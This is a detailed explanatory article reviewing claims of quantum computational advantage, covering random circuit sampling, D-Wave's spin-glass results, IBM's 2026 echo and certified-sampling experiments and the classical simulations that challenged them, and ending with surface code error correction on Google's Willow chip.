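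Hangleiter therefore prefers to define the task by fidelity. The computer must prepare a quantum state with at least a given fidelity to the ideal one, and must be able to produce strings from it using any measurement someone then chooses. Without the second condition, anyone could pass by flipping coins, because some state with a fidelity of about 0.79 gives completely random strings when measured in the standard way. Quantum Frontiers' *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, a blog version of his argument, leaves this condition out.

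He argues that the later experiments succeeded by this definition. The evidence for their fidelity is indirect, "a proxy of a proxy", but estimates from smaller circuits, simplified circuits and measured error rates all agree. He compares the situation to the Bell tests of the 1980s, which showed that separated particles are more strongly correlated than any theory without faster-than-light influences allows. Physicists took decades to close the loopholes in those tests, but few doubted the result in the meantime.

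The comparison with Bell tests works well for the quantum side of the claim but less well for the classical side. A Bell test has to exceed a limit set by a mathematical theorem, while a quantum computer only has to beat the best classical method found so far.

Hangleiter addresses a version of this objection, which he considers probably the strongest. The theoretical evidence that random circuits are hard to simulate applies to nearly perfect machines, but the superconducting chips have fidelities of around 0.1%. He replies that researchers have tried hard for years to find an efficient way to simulate noisy circuits and have failed. Quantinuum's fidelities of around 10% also weaken the objection, since they are much closer to the range the theory covers.

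He also concedes that nobody claimed to solve his fidelity-based task in 2019. Google's stated aim was to achieve a high enough score. As with ignition at Livermore, the definition that best fits the physics became the standard of success only after the experiment.

### Kalai's objections

The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued for two decades that quantum computers cannot work. He wrote in *The Quantum Computer Puzzle (Expanded Version)* (2016) that his models of noise could become part of a scientific proof that quantum supremacy "is not a real phenomenon". In *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026), he still expects even the early milestones to be impossible.

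Kalai argues on theoretical grounds that noise destroys the features that make a quantum computer's output hard to simulate. If each operation has a fixed chance of error, the output becomes easy for an ordinary computer to imitate as the machine grows. Other researchers have since proved a result of this kind for random circuits. The argument has also had practical success, since Kalai's earlier work with Guy Kindler on experiments that use light led to efficient simulations of those experiments.

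Hangleiter answers that error rates have not stayed fixed. Engineers have cut them faster than the number of qubits has grown, and he expects error correction to continue the trend. The two men therefore disagree mainly about engineering. If error rates stop falling and error correction fails, Kalai's result will apply to larger machines. It has little bearing on existing machines of 60 or 80 qubits, because an "efficient" method can still be too slow to use at that size.

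Kalai's other objections concern Google's data. He and several colleagues found that the strings from 2019 differ substantially from what Google's own model of the noise predicts. He also thinks the team's predictions of the score, based on the error rates of individual parts, were suspiciously accurate, and that some of the raw data needed to check them is missing. He suspects "classical-computing interference", meaning that the researchers may have calibrated the chip or selected data with knowledge of the ideal output, which could raise the score by classical means.

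Kalai proposes a much easier test, which is to produce half a million strings from 20-qubit circuits with 14 cycles, with a score above 0.2 and no such interference. This is a good test because such a small circuit has only about a million possible strings, so anyone with an ordinary computer can check the score directly. Google claimed to have done better than this in 2019, but he finds no conclusive evidence that anybody has.

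He acknowledges in a footnote that the claims made since the first experiments are much stronger and take improved classical methods into account. But he distrusts the accompanying estimates of how long a classical computer would take, which have grown from thousands of years to billions and, for a recent experiment with light, to more than 10⁴² years. He argues that more spectacular comparisons need more independent checking.

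### Nineteen seconds against a century

BlueQubit, a company in San Francisco, added another such estimate in autumn 2026. Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* that they ran 61 qubits for 36 cycles on IBM's Nighthawk r2 processor. They collected a million strings in 19 seconds and estimated that Frontier, a much faster supercomputer than Summit, would need about 110 years for the same task.

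The processor is available through IBM's cloud service, and the team used its standard software with no special calibration. They estimated the fidelity in two ways. First, they removed gates to split the circuit into three or four separate patches, each small enough to simulate exactly, and multiplied the patches' scores. Second, they ran a circuit forwards and then in reverse, and counted how often the qubits returned to their starting state. The two estimates agreed at every length from 20 to 40 cycles, and were about 0.002 at 36 cycles.

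This experiment also comes close to passing Kalai's test. The three patches had 20 or 21 qubits each. At 20 cycles, the team's fitted curve implies an average score of about 0.28 per patch, while Kalai asks for only 0.2 on shorter circuits. The team used a different two-qubit gate than Google and collected at most 55,000 strings per circuit instead of half a million. But the machine is open to outside users, so Kalai or anyone else could run the full test.

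The 110 years comes from a simple formula:

operations = 8 · 10 · N · F · C

N is the number of strings, here a million, and the simulation has to calculate about 10 probabilities for each string it keeps. C is the number of multiplications for one exact probability, about 6.6 × 10²¹, and each multiplication counts as 8 basic operations. F is the fidelity, here 0.0023, and a simulation with lower fidelity needs proportionally less work. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations. The team assumed that Frontier would run at 20% of its top speed.

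The same figures show why nobody can check the full circuit's score. Frontier would need almost two days to compute a single exact probability, and nearly 5,000 years to compute a million of them. Low fidelity reduces the computation needed to imitate an experiment, but not the computation needed to verify it.

Sedrakyan and colleagues were more careful than Google had been in 2019. They assumed unlimited memory, which favours the classical computer and avoids the mistake IBM had complained about. Real memory limits could make the calculation take many orders of magnitude longer. But the formula treats each probability as a separate calculation, while the best simulations reuse most of the work. For the 2019 experiment, the formula gives 14 days on Frontier, but Google has since estimated that a method with reuse would take six seconds, which is about 200,000 times faster. The same speedup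 would reduce BlueQubit's 110 years to about five hours, although reuse probably helps less with longer circuits. The team lists this and other ways the time could fall, and adds that "the history of this benchmark says some will".

They also applied the formula to the earlier experiments, which makes it possible to compare them on the same basis.

| Experiment | Qubits | Cycles | Fidelity | Estimated time on Frontier |
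|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | 53 | 20 | 0.002 | 14 days |
| USTC, first of 2021 | 56 | 20 | 0.0006 | 45 days |
| USTC, second of 2021 | 60 | 24 | 0.0003 | 1.6 years |
| Quantinuum H2 | 56 | 20 | 0.17 | 70 years |
| BlueQubit on IBM Nighthawk r2 | 61 | 36 | 0.0023 | 110 years |
| Google, 2023 | 67 | 32 | 0.001 | 1,500 years |
| USTC Zuchongzhi 3.0 | 83 | 32 | 0.00025 | 210 million years |
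| Quantinuum Helios | 98 | 26 | 0.045 | 3 × 10¹⁴ years |

BlueQubit's result is far from the strongest on this list, and someone may well simulate it before the others. Its main contribution is that outsiders can repeat it, since the whole experiment took about 11 minutes of processor time. Helios is the best case for quantum advantage. Even if classical simulation became 200,000 times faster, it would still take more than a billion years, and Helios's fidelity of 0.045 is high enough to detect clearly from a few thousand strings.

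### Losing a milestone

The National Ignition Facility's December 2022 shot had a gain of 1.54, and later machines cannot change that. Google's 2019 claim is less secure because it included a statement about computers that Google had not tested. How much of the claim still holds depends on what Google said it had beaten.

If quantum supremacy means doing a task faster than any classical method known at the time, Google probably achieved it. In October 2019, the fastest classical alternative was IBM's, which was estimated to take 2.5 days, far longer than Google's 200 seconds. This remains true even though later classical methods have surpassed Google's result.

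If the claim means the task was beyond the computers of 2019, it was probably wrong from the start. Of the 60 graphics processors in the five-day run, 48 were of a model already on sale in 2019, and Summit had thousands of them. The hardware was good enough, and only the method was missing. Google's estimate that a supercomputer "would require approximately 10,000 years" was based on the best method the company knew, but it was worded as if it applied to any method.

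In a stricter sense, quantum supremacy means that no ordinary computer could ever do the task in a reasonable time. No experiment can establish this; mathematicians would have to prove it, and nobody has come close.

Quantum computers have kept their lead in running random circuits, even though classical computers caught up with Google's first experiment. Zhao and colleagues finished simulating that experiment in August 2023, four months after Google announced its experiments with 67 and 70 qubits. Since 2019, classical computers have never caught up with every random circuit that a quantum computer had run. People who dismissed quantum advantage because of the simulations were judging it by its weakest example.

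The estimates of classical runtime still deserve less trust than the experiments. Researchers took two years to weakly refute Google's estimate of 10,000 years and nearly five to refute it fully, even though the circuits and outputs were public. BlueQubit has also published its circuits and outputs, and attempts to lower its estimate of 110 years have barely begun.

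## Quantum advantage on scientific problems that are hard to check

Random circuit sampling has no use beyond comparing quantum computers with classical ones, so since 2023 several groups have claimed an advantage on a problem scientists care about. They predict how a large collection of interacting quantum particles changes over time. These particles follow the same rules as qubits, so a quantum computer can imitate them fairly directly. A full classical description of them doubles in size with each added particle.

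The result of simulating a magnet is hard to check because, unlike a factorisation, it has no quick test. Researchers have mostly trusted a quantum computer's answer when it agreed with a classical one. Barron, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification*, call this standard circular, because quantum computers are meant for problems where classical calculations are unreliable. A quantum computer shows no advantage if a classical computer can confirm its answer, but without that confirmation it is hard to know whether the answer is right.

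*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) also warns that researchers may claim an advantage on a problem that few people have tried to solve classically. The classical record on such a problem can change "from one day to the next".

### IBM's utility experiment

In June 2023, IBM researchers used 127 qubits to simulate a simple magnet. Each qubit stood for a spin, a tiny magnet that points up or down and influences its neighbours. Regular pulses tipped all the spins at once. The team measured averages, some for single spins and some for combinations of 10 or 17. Noise shrinks such averages, so the team also ran the circuits with added noise and extrapolated the results back to zero noise.

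For the harder circuits, the team compared its results with two kinds of classical simulation, and both failed. According to the review *Quantum Advantage* (2026), the team attributed the failures to growing entanglement, a quantum link between spins that makes it impossible to describe each one separately. The team concluded that its processor had outperformed the best classical simulations.

That conclusion was out of date almost immediately. A fast classical simulation of the experiment appeared the same month, according to *monoprop* (2026), a paper on simulation software, and several more followed. *Quantum Advantage* reports that one of them was faster and more accurate than the processor, even for the combinations of 10 and 17 spins.

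IBM had claimed "utility" rather than the stronger "supremacy", and the experiment did get meaningful numbers out of a noisy 127-qubit machine. But the failure of two classical methods was weak evidence that all classical methods would fail. The experiment also illustrates the circularity that Barron and colleagues describe, because outsiders could judge the accuracy of IBM's hardest results only after a classical method had produced better ones.

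### Tensor networks and belief propagation

The tensor network method that beat IBM's processor also features in the dispute over D-Wave's claim. A tensor network replaces one enormous list of numbers with many small tables.

A full description of 100 spins on a 10 × 10 grid needs 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10³⁰. A tensor network instead uses one table of numbers for each spin and connects the tables of neighbouring spins. Each connection is an index with χ possible values, where χ is the bond dimension. A spin with four neighbours needs a table of 2 · χ⁴ numbers. With χ = 8, that is 8,192 numbers, so the whole grid needs fewer than a million.

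The saving limits how much entanglement the program can represent, because a connection with χ values can carry at most log₂χ units. A cut through the middle of the grid crosses 10 connections, which together carry up to 30 units if χ is 8. If the spins become more entangled than that, the program has to discard information.

The shape of the network matters too. The oldest kind, the matrix product state, arranges the tables in a chain. A chain running through the same grid might have only one connection at the middle cut, so it would need a χ of about a billion to carry 30 units. A network shaped like the system it describes can therefore handle some cases that a chain can't.

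To update a table or read an average from it, the program must account for how the rest of the network affects that table. Combining all the tables exactly takes too much computation on a grid because the connections form loops. Belief propagation approximates the effect by calculating, for each connection, a small summary of everything on the far side. The program calculates each summary from the summaries at the next connections along, and repeats this until they stop changing.

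Belief propagation is exact if the network has no loops, and it works well if the loops are long or the correlations around them are weak. The smallest loops on IBM's chip contain 12 qubits, which makes the chip an easy case. In a cubic lattice, the smallest loops have only four spins.

### D-Wave's spin glasses

D-Wave builds quantum annealers, which change all their qubits together in one smooth sweep instead of running a circuit of gates. The operator first sets how strongly each pair of connected qubits interacts. Each qubit acts as a spin, and a sideways magnetic field initially holds it in an equal combination of up and down. The sweep removes this field while strengthening the interactions, and the machine then reads every spin.

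In March 2025, D-Wave and its collaborators published a paper in *Science* on simulating spin glasses. In a spin glass, some pairs of spins have lower energy when they point the same way and others when they point opposite ways, with no regular pattern, so no arrangement gives every pair its lowest energy. The task was to sample the spins' final states after sweeps of 7 to 40 nanoseconds. The team used square, cubic and diamond lattices, and a "biclique", in which the spins form two groups and each spin interacts with every spin in the other group.

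In its press release *Beyond Classical*, D-Wave called its result the "first and only demonstration of quantum computational supremacy on a useful problem". According to the news site ForkLog, the company estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need nearly a million years for the largest cases.

Nobody could check those cases directly, so the team looked at how correlations between spins grew as the sweep became slower. In theory, this growth should follow a particular exponent, and the annealer reproduced that exponent over hundreds to thousands of spin glasses in each setting. This is good evidence that the machine follows the right physics on average, but weaker evidence about any single spin glass, because errors that vary from one to the next could cancel out in the average.

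Daniel Lidar, a physicist who had worked with D-Wave before but not on this paper, called it "quite the breakthrough" in Physics World's *D-Wave Systems claims quantum advantage but some physicists are not convinced*. He was impressed that the sweep could finish before the qubits lost their quantum behaviour.

Two replies using classical computation appeared at about the same time as the paper. Linda Mauron and Giuseppe Carleo, at the Swiss university EPFL, tracked the spins by updating a formula with many adjustable parameters step by step. Their errors in the correlations were below 7% for up to 128 spins on a diamond lattice, according to The Quantum Insider's *D-Wave CEO Responds to Criticisms About Quantum Supremacy Claim*. Alan Baratz, D-Wave's chief executive, said that such comparisons misrepresented the scope of the company's results.

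The stronger reply came from Joseph Tindall and colleagues at Boston University and the Flatiron Institute, a research institute in New York. In *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks* (2025), they matched the shape of the network to the lattice and used belief propagation to follow the sweep. They then calculated the correlations with more elaborate versions of belief propagation, some of which correct for loops. According to Parameter, a finance site, Tindall did many of the preliminary calculations on an ordinary laptop. *Science* published this paper too, in May 2026.

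Miles Stoudenmire, a member of the Flatiron team, also objected that D-Wave had tested only the best classical methods available when it released an earlier version of its paper, a year before publication, according to FirstPrinciples. This is a fair objection to the word "supremacy" in a March 2025 press release, though slow peer review partly explains why the comparison was out of date.

D-Wave's researchers conceded some ground early. In *Comment on* (2025), their answer to the preprint, they called the classical simulations impressive and acknowledged that the errors were in some cases lower than the annealer's. On 26 May 2026, after *Science* had published the Flatiron paper, D-Wave issued a statement, which Boardroom Alpha carries. It repeats objections that the company's researchers had made in March 2025, when only the preprint existed:

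- Tindall's team did not attempt the most complex lattice.
- It did not reproduce the largest three-dimensional simulations.
- It left out the "low-precision" spin glasses, whose interactions take only a few different strengths and in which correlations grow fastest.
- It calculated neither correlations among four spins nor samples of the whole system.

The last objection is the strongest, because it concerns the task itself. D-Wave had claimed to produce samples, from which anyone can calculate any average. Tindall's team calculated averages for single spins and for pairs, which are not enough to reconstruct the samples. But pair correlations were among the main quantities D-Wave had used to show that its results were right.

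The statement also says that belief propagation fails for strongly coupled three-dimensional spin glasses. This is plausible, since the method handles both strong coupling and short loops poorly. But the paper cited in the statement used a quantum processor as the reference for judging the classical simulations, so the argument will persuade only readers who already trust the processor in that range.

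| Part of D-Wave's claim | Status after May 2026 |
|---|---|
| The annealer follows the quantum physics of spin glasses | Stands. Tindall's team also described its results as faithful |
| Classical methods can't match its pair correlations in two and three dimensions | Falls for some lattices and settings, by D-Wave's own account |
| The same for the largest three-dimensional lattices | Untested by Tindall's team |
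| The same for the biclique | Untested by Tindall's team |
| The same for low-precision spin glasses | Untested by Tindall's team |
| Classical methods can't produce four-spin correlations or full samples | Untested by Tindall's team |
| Classical methods fail when the spins are strongly coupled in three dimensions | Supported for belief propagation only, with a quantum processor as the reference |
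| The problem is useful | Weakly supported. The spin glasses were random and did not represent a particular material |

Headlines on both sides have been broader than this. Physics World titled an article *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks* (Hernández, 2026), but its summary says only that classical computation is more accurate for "some" spin glasses. D-Wave had combined many tasks into a single claim of supremacy, so one part could fail without settling whether the rest was true. Separate claims for each lattice and measurement would have been less impressive but much easier to judge.

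### Answers that another machine can repeat

In October 2025, Google claimed a quantum advantage for an algorithm called Quantum Echoes and described the result as verifiable. Its quantum processor runs a circuit forwards, disturbs a qubit, and then runs the circuit in reverse. Without the disturbance, the two halves would cancel and the qubits would return to their starting state. How closely they return to that state shows how far the disturbance has spread. Google estimated that a leading supercomputer would take about 13,000 times as long as the quantum processor.

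Google used "verifiable" to mean that another quantum computer of similar quality could repeat the calculation and get the same answer. Random circuits do not allow this, because even a perfect machine gives a different string each time. An echo is an average, so researchers can compare the single number that each machine produces. Agreement does not prove that the number is right, since both machines might be wrong in the same way, but it means the claim no longer depends on one laboratory's hardware.

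Two of the three papers in IBM's announcement of 30 July 2026, *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, take up this idea. In one, Barron and colleagues, from IBM and the company Algorithmiq, measured a related kind of echo on 56 qubits. Their main circuit had 1,488 two-qubit gates. They designed it so that the disturbance spreads quickly through some qubits and slowly through others, a pattern that is difficult for classical methods to handle.

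They corrected for noise with a simple rule:

estimated echo = (measured echo with the disturbance) / (measured echo without it)

Without the disturbance, a perfect machine would give 1. If the real machine gives 0.2, noise has reduced the echo to a fifth. If the real machine gives 0.1 with the disturbance, dividing by 0.2 gives an estimate of 0.5. The rule assumes that noise reduces both echoes by the same factor.

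Two leading classical methods disagreed with each other in the middle of the range of circuits, and neither matched the quantum computer there. Belief propagation matched the quantum result at one end of the range, where most of the entanglement cancelled out. Pauli propagation, which traces the measured quantity backwards through the circuit as a sum of simple terms, seemed to match it at the other end. The program kept up to 500 million of these terms.

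The team therefore tested the assumption behind its correction by slowing the gates, adding artificial noise and moving the experiment to a second IBM processor. The raw echoes varied by a factor of two, but the corrected ones stayed within 0.03 of each other. If noise affected the two echoes differently, changing its strength should usually have changed the corrected result. This is decent evidence for the assumption, though the correction gave slightly high results in shallower circuits with known answers. Barron and colleagues therefore claim only that their estimate is the most credible of those they compared.

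They also tried a correction with error bounds. It uses a detailed model of the machine's noise to cancel the errors on average, but it requires many more runs. The bounds held, but only for shallow circuits that a classical computer could also handle. For the main circuit, the method would need somewhat better hardware.

*Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation* (Leviatan, Watad and colleagues, 2026) goes further with outside checks. The team, from the company Qedma, the Japanese institute RIKEN, BlueQubit and IBM, simulated magnets of 51 and 74 spins that receive regular pulses. Such a magnet normally absorbs energy until its spins point at random. But in simulations of small magnets with certain settings, the magnetisation rose and fell for a long time, with a period about four times that of the pulses. The team wanted to know whether this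 also happens in large magnets.

For the 51-spin magnet, the quantum results agreed with reliable classical ones for about 11 cycles of pulses. After that, none of the classical methods the team tried gave a stable answer, including a Pauli method that kept about a trillion terms on 12,888 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. For the later cycles, the team compared two ways of correcting for noise and repeated selected cycles on Quantinuum's trapped-ion computers. Quantinuum's computers have different sources of error from IBM's, so agreement between the two is more convincing than agreement between two IBM chips.

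The oscillations shrank surprisingly slowly as the magnet grew, and the team concluded that they probably persist in an infinitely large one. If this holds up, it will be a finding about physics as well as computers. But the team chose the settings by scanning many simulations of 21 spins for a combination that produced both a clear signal and a lot of entanglement. That was sensible on a noisy machine, but it makes this the kind of newly invented problem that *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* warns about.

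### A lower bound on fidelity

IBM presented the third paper as joint work with the University of Chicago. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) returns to sampling, for which there are stronger theoretical arguments that classical computers will struggle, and tries to fix the problem of checking. In 2019, Google had to infer the fidelity of its hard circuit from easier ones. Martiel's team also starts from an easier circuit, but has an argument that limits how much lower the hard circuit's fidelity can be.

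1. **Build a checkable reference circuit.** The team arranged 64 qubits in a ring and ran 73 layers of two-qubit gates. All the gates came from a special set called Clifford gates. These can entangle qubits as much as any others, but a classical computer can follow them easily. It can therefore list measurements whose outcomes are certain on a perfect machine.

2. **Add error checks.** Twelve extra qubits test for errors while the circuit runs, and the team discards every run in which a test fails. Only about one run in 2,600 survives. The discarding raises the fidelity 131-fold, from roughly 0.003.

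3. **Measure the reference fidelity.** The team picked 80 of the predictable measurements at random and made each one 250,000 times. The average result among the surviving runs gives the fidelity directly, without assumptions about the noise. It was 0.38 ± 0.01.

4. **Insert the hard gates.** The team then added 314 T gates, which are not Clifford gates. For one family of simulations, the work is thought to grow at least as fast as 2^(0.228 · t), where t is the number of T gates. For 314 of them, that is more than 10²¹ terms. The team put T gates only in places where they do not affect the error checks.

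5. **Bound the fidelity of the hard circuit.** If F₁ is the fidelity of the reference circuit and F₂ that of the hard one, then

F₂ ≥ F₁ − P(harmless error, given that the run survives)

The argument for this inequality is that the T gates do not change which errors the checks catch, so the same errors survive in both circuits. A surviving run without errors is still perfect after the T gates are added. A run with a harmful error contributed nothing to F₁, so it can't lower the fidelity further. The only possible loss comes from errors that did no damage in the reference circuit but might do some in the hard one. The team simulated different kinds of noise and estimated this loss at no more than about 0.01. Taking the pessimistic end of each error range gives a fidelity of at least 0.349.

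The bound depends on three assumptions about the machine. The first is that errors behave like random flips of the qubits, though the errors can be strong, uneven and correlated. The team randomises the gates to make this more likely. The second assumption is that the noise is the same in both circuits, and the third is that the T gates add no noise. The third is reasonable on IBM's hardware, where a T gate only shifts the timing reference for later pulses.

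Both circuits passed the error checks equally often, as they should if the assumptions hold. But Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that the checks would miss a certain kind of T-gate error that lowers the fidelity, though they consider such an error physically unrealistic. The bound also held when they tested it with 5 and with 75 T gates, where other measures of fidelity are available, and with easier gates in place of the T gates. An outsider who did not trust IBM's description of its machine still could not confirm the result from the output strings alone.

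### The first version and its simulation

IBM announced a different experiment in July. It used 70 qubits in an open chain, with 70 layers and 468 T gates, and produced 2,051 strings in 16.1 minutes with a fidelity of at least 0.284. Manabe, Gu and Pan simulated it within weeks (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, 2026).

Manabe's team treated the circuit as a flat sheet of small tables, with the qubits along one side and time along the other. A simulation normally moves forward in time and tracks all 70 qubits. The team instead started at one end of the chain of qubits and moved along it, tracking the layers. Each two-qubit gate in the circuit creates only a two-valued connection, and each pair of neighbours interacts in every other layer, so the largest table needed 2³⁵ numbers. When IBM's automated search for a good order in which to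 combine the tables ignored memory limits, the largest table had 2⁴³ numbers, 256 times as many. With memory limited, the search reduced this to 2³⁰, but that required more computation.

The team had added 468 T gates to defeat other methods, but the gates made no difference to this one. Each acts on one qubit, so the program can absorb it into a neighbouring table without making the table larger.

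Manabe's team used 256 graphics processors to calculate the exact probabilities of all 2,051 strings in 37.3 minutes. They estimated that matching the experiment's imperfect fidelity would take about 10.6 minutes, which is faster than the quantum computer. They did not do that shorter run, but the claim of quantum advantage for this circuit was effectively lost.

Their calculation also gave an independent fidelity estimate of 0.35, with a 95% range of 0.30 to 0.40, which is consistent with the team's bound of 0.284. The result therefore refuted the claim that the circuit was too hard to simulate, but supported the method for certifying it.

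Martiel's team responded by joining the ends of the chain into a ring, so a classical program has no end to start from. Manabe and colleagues calculate that this multiplies the work by 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, for a circuit of 70 qubits and 70 layers. Computing a single exact probability for the revised circuit would take about 10²⁶ multiplications. At the speeds they measured, 1,024 of the same graphics processors would need well over a century to do this, and imitating the experiment would take hundreds of such probabilities.

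This estimate covers only exact tensor-network methods. Manabe, Gu and Pan have also joined the team behind the revised paper, so new critics have yet to test the revised circuit. The team expects simulation times to change as methods improve.

### The Quantum Advantage Tracker

IBM, Algorithmiq, BlueQubit and researchers at the Flatiron Institute launched the Quantum Advantage Tracker in November 2025 to make this back-and-forth easier to follow. The public website lists claims of quantum advantage alongside classical attempts at the same problems. IBM says Q-CTRL, BlueQubit and the Birla Institute of Technology and Science, Pilani, have submitted candidates. Barron and colleagues direct readers to the site for new estimates of their echo.

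A shared online list addresses one weakness of earlier claims, which is that their classical comparisons could be out of date. Stoudenmire complained that D-Wave's paper compared the annealer with classical methods that were a year old by the time of publication. The list can include a better method the day it appears.

However, three of the organisations that set up the Tracker have their own claims to defend. The Flatiron Institute's involvement helps, because its researchers have produced some of the strongest classical replies. A claim can also stay on the list because nobody has spent much time on it. The open-chain circuit seemed safe from classical simulation until three people found the right direction in which to sweep it, and a problem that attracts less attention than an IBM announcement might go unsolved for much longer.

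The Tracker also can't resolve disagreements between estimates. For the echo experiment, it can show the quantum estimate next to the classical ones, but readers still have to decide which to believe.

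## Logical qubits and the error-correction threshold

The revised version of IBM's July 2026 sampling experiment kept only about one run in 2,600, because its checks could detect errors but not repair them. A circuit ten times as long would have left practically no runs. Long computations have to repair errors as they go, and logical qubits are meant to make that possible. Since 2023, laboratories have announced experiments with anywhere from one logical qubit to 94. These numbers are not comparable, because researchers use "logical qubit" for encoded qubits of very different quality.

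### Encoding and code distance

In the surface code, which Google uses, one logical qubit occupies a d × d grid of data qubits with d² − 1 measure qubits between them. The total is 2d² − 1 physical qubits, or 17 for d = 3, 49 for d = 5 and 97 for d = 7.

Each measure qubit repeatedly checks the parity of up to four neighbouring data qubits (roughly, whether an even or odd number have flipped). Some checks detect bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and others detect phase flips, which change the sign between the two parts of α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. An error on a data qubit changes the results of the checks around it. A decoder, a program running on an ordinary computer, uses these changes to infer the most likely errors.

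A chain of errors from one edge of the grid to the opposite edge satisfies every check, so it goes undetected, but it still changes the logical qubit. The number of errors in the shortest such chain is the code distance, d. *Logical quantum processor based on reconfigurable atom arrays* (Bluvstein, Evered and colleagues, 2023) explains that a code of distance d can detect any combination of up to d − 1 errors but can correct only (d − 1)/2, rounded down. A code of distance 3 can therefore correct one error, and a code of distance 2 can't correct any. Correction is harder than detection because the decoder has to choose between sets of errors that would change the same checks. At distance 7, the same changed checks might come from three errors or from the four that would complete the chain. The decoder assumes there were three, and if there were really four, the correction it applies completes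 the chain and causes a logical error.

### The threshold

A logical error therefore takes at least (d + 1)/2 physical errors. If each physical operation fails with probability p, a larger code needs more failures at once, but it also has more places where they can happen. The usual approximation for the net effect is

ε_d ∝ (p / p_threshold)^((d+1)/2)

where ε_d is the logical error rate per cycle of checks. If p is below the threshold, a larger code gives fewer logical errors. If p is above it, a larger code makes things worse.

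Preskill shows where the threshold comes from in *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021). Take a simplified case in which the checks themselves never fail. A chain of length ℓ can start in about d places and has at most three directions to go at each step, so there are at most d · 3^ℓ chains. At least half the links must be real errors, since otherwise the decoder would have found the right explanation. There are at most 2^ℓ ways to choose which links those are, and the errors occur together with a probability of at most p^(ℓ/2). Multiplying these and adding up all chains of length d or more gives

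P(logical error) ≤ d · Σ (36p)^(ℓ/2)

If p is below 1/36 (about 2.8%), each term is smaller than the one before, and the sum shrinks exponentially as d grows. Preskill notes that the argument is crude and that the true threshold in this case is higher.

In a real machine, the gates and measurements that carry out the checks also fail, which lowers the threshold. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) simulates this for distances from 3 to 17 and finds a threshold of 0.7–0.8%. It gives a range of roughly 0.7–1.1% for other noise models and decoders.

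Being just below the threshold is not much use. In the same simulations, at a physical error rate of 0.5%, going from distance 3 to distance 17 reduced logical errors only about 15-fold, while the number of physical qubits rose from 17 to 577. Researchers therefore report how far below the threshold they are, using the suppression factor

Λ = ε_d / ε_(d+2) ≈ p_threshold / p

Λ (lambda) is the factor by which logical errors fall when the distance increases by two. It is 1 when the physical error rate is at the threshold and about 10 when that rate is a tenth of the threshold.

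### Google's Willow result

In December 2024, Google Quantum AI and collaborators published *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, the first clear demonstration of a surface code below the threshold. They used Willow, a chip with 105 superconducting qubits, to store a logical qubit for up to 250 cycles, and compared nine grids of distance 3, four of distance 5 and one of distance 7. The logical error rate fell by an average factor (Λ) of 2.14 ± 0.02 each time the distance increased by two, reaching 0.143% per cycle at distance 7. The distance-7 qubit kept its information for 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

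The team could measure Λ by comparing small grids with large ones, without knowing the exact threshold. A better classical algorithm overturned Google's supremacy claim, but one can't overturn this comparison, because it was between parts of the same machine.

*Nature* published the referees' reports with the paper in a *Peer Review File*. One referee explained that Google's earlier attempt, in 2023, was inconclusive because its ratio between distances 3 and 5 was 1.04, barely above 1, and very small codes behave unusually near the threshold. The new paper's ratio was much more convincing because it was above 2 and persisted up to distance 7.

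Another referee called the work a landmark but objected to how the abstract combined results from two chips. The distance-7 code ran on Willow, while the real-time decoding and the tests of very rare errors used a 72-qubit chip. The referee wrote that combining them "looks like cherry-picking of data over multiple systems" and recommended publication only after further revisions.

The decoder affects the result. The 0.143% error rate came from a neural network that analysed the data afterwards. It needs 24 microseconds for each cycle, while the hardware completes a cycle in 1.1 microseconds. Another slow decoder gave 0.171% and a Λ of 2.04 on the same data. On the smaller chip, a decoder fast enough to keep up with the hardware gave 0.35% at distance 5, compared with 0.27% for the neural network. Λ was still about 2 with the fast decoder, so the main claim holds, but the decoder that gave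 the best error rate was not yet fast enough to guide a computation as it ran.

Even the fast decoder took 63 microseconds after the last check to produce its result, and some logical operations have to wait for that result. A third referee thought "real-time" was too strong a term for a delay of more than 50 cycles. Google used the term to mean that no backlog builds up.

### From distance 7 to distance 27

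An error rate of 0.143% is far too high for useful computations. Google Quantum AI estimated that a logical qubit would need distance 27, or 1,457 physical qubits, to get down to one error in a million cycles. The estimate follows from Λ, the factor by which the error rate falls each time the distance increases by two. The error rate has to fall by a factor of 1,430. With Λ at 2.14, nine increases reduce it by a factor of about 940 and ten by about 2,000, so ten are needed, which takes the distance from 7 to 27.

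Better hardware reduces this number quickly. One referee described a Λ of 10 as the standard target for practical error correction. The table applies the scaling formula to both values, assuming everything else about Willow stays the same.

| Logical error rate per cycle | Physical qubits at Λ = 2.14 | Physical qubits at Λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1,457 (distance 27) | 161 (distance 9) |
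| One in a trillion | 7,937 (distance 63) | 881 (distance 21) |

The extrapolation assumes that a chip with thousands of qubits would have the same physical error rate as Willow. The share of checks that detected an error had already risen slightly, from 7.7% at distance 3 to 8.7% at distance 7. Google attributed the rise to edge effects and unwanted coupling between qubits, and expected it to level off. A referee pointed out that a continued rise could prevent error correction at larger scales. In Google's announcement of the result, *Making quantum error correction work*, Newman and Satzinger (2024) also ask whether a processor with 1,000 or a million qubits can perform as well.

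The formula also assumes that errors are mostly independent. The team tested this with repetition codes, which protect against only one type of error but reach much lower error rates with the same number of qubits. Logical errors fell steeply up to about distance 15, then levelled off at one in 10 billion cycles because, about once an hour, a burst of errors hit around 30 neighbouring qubits at once. Google didn't know what caused the bursts. Unless engineers remove them, the bottom row of the table is probably out of reach however many qubits they add. On an earlier chip, high-energy radiation had caused errors to level off at one in a million, and a change in the qubits' design fixed the problem.

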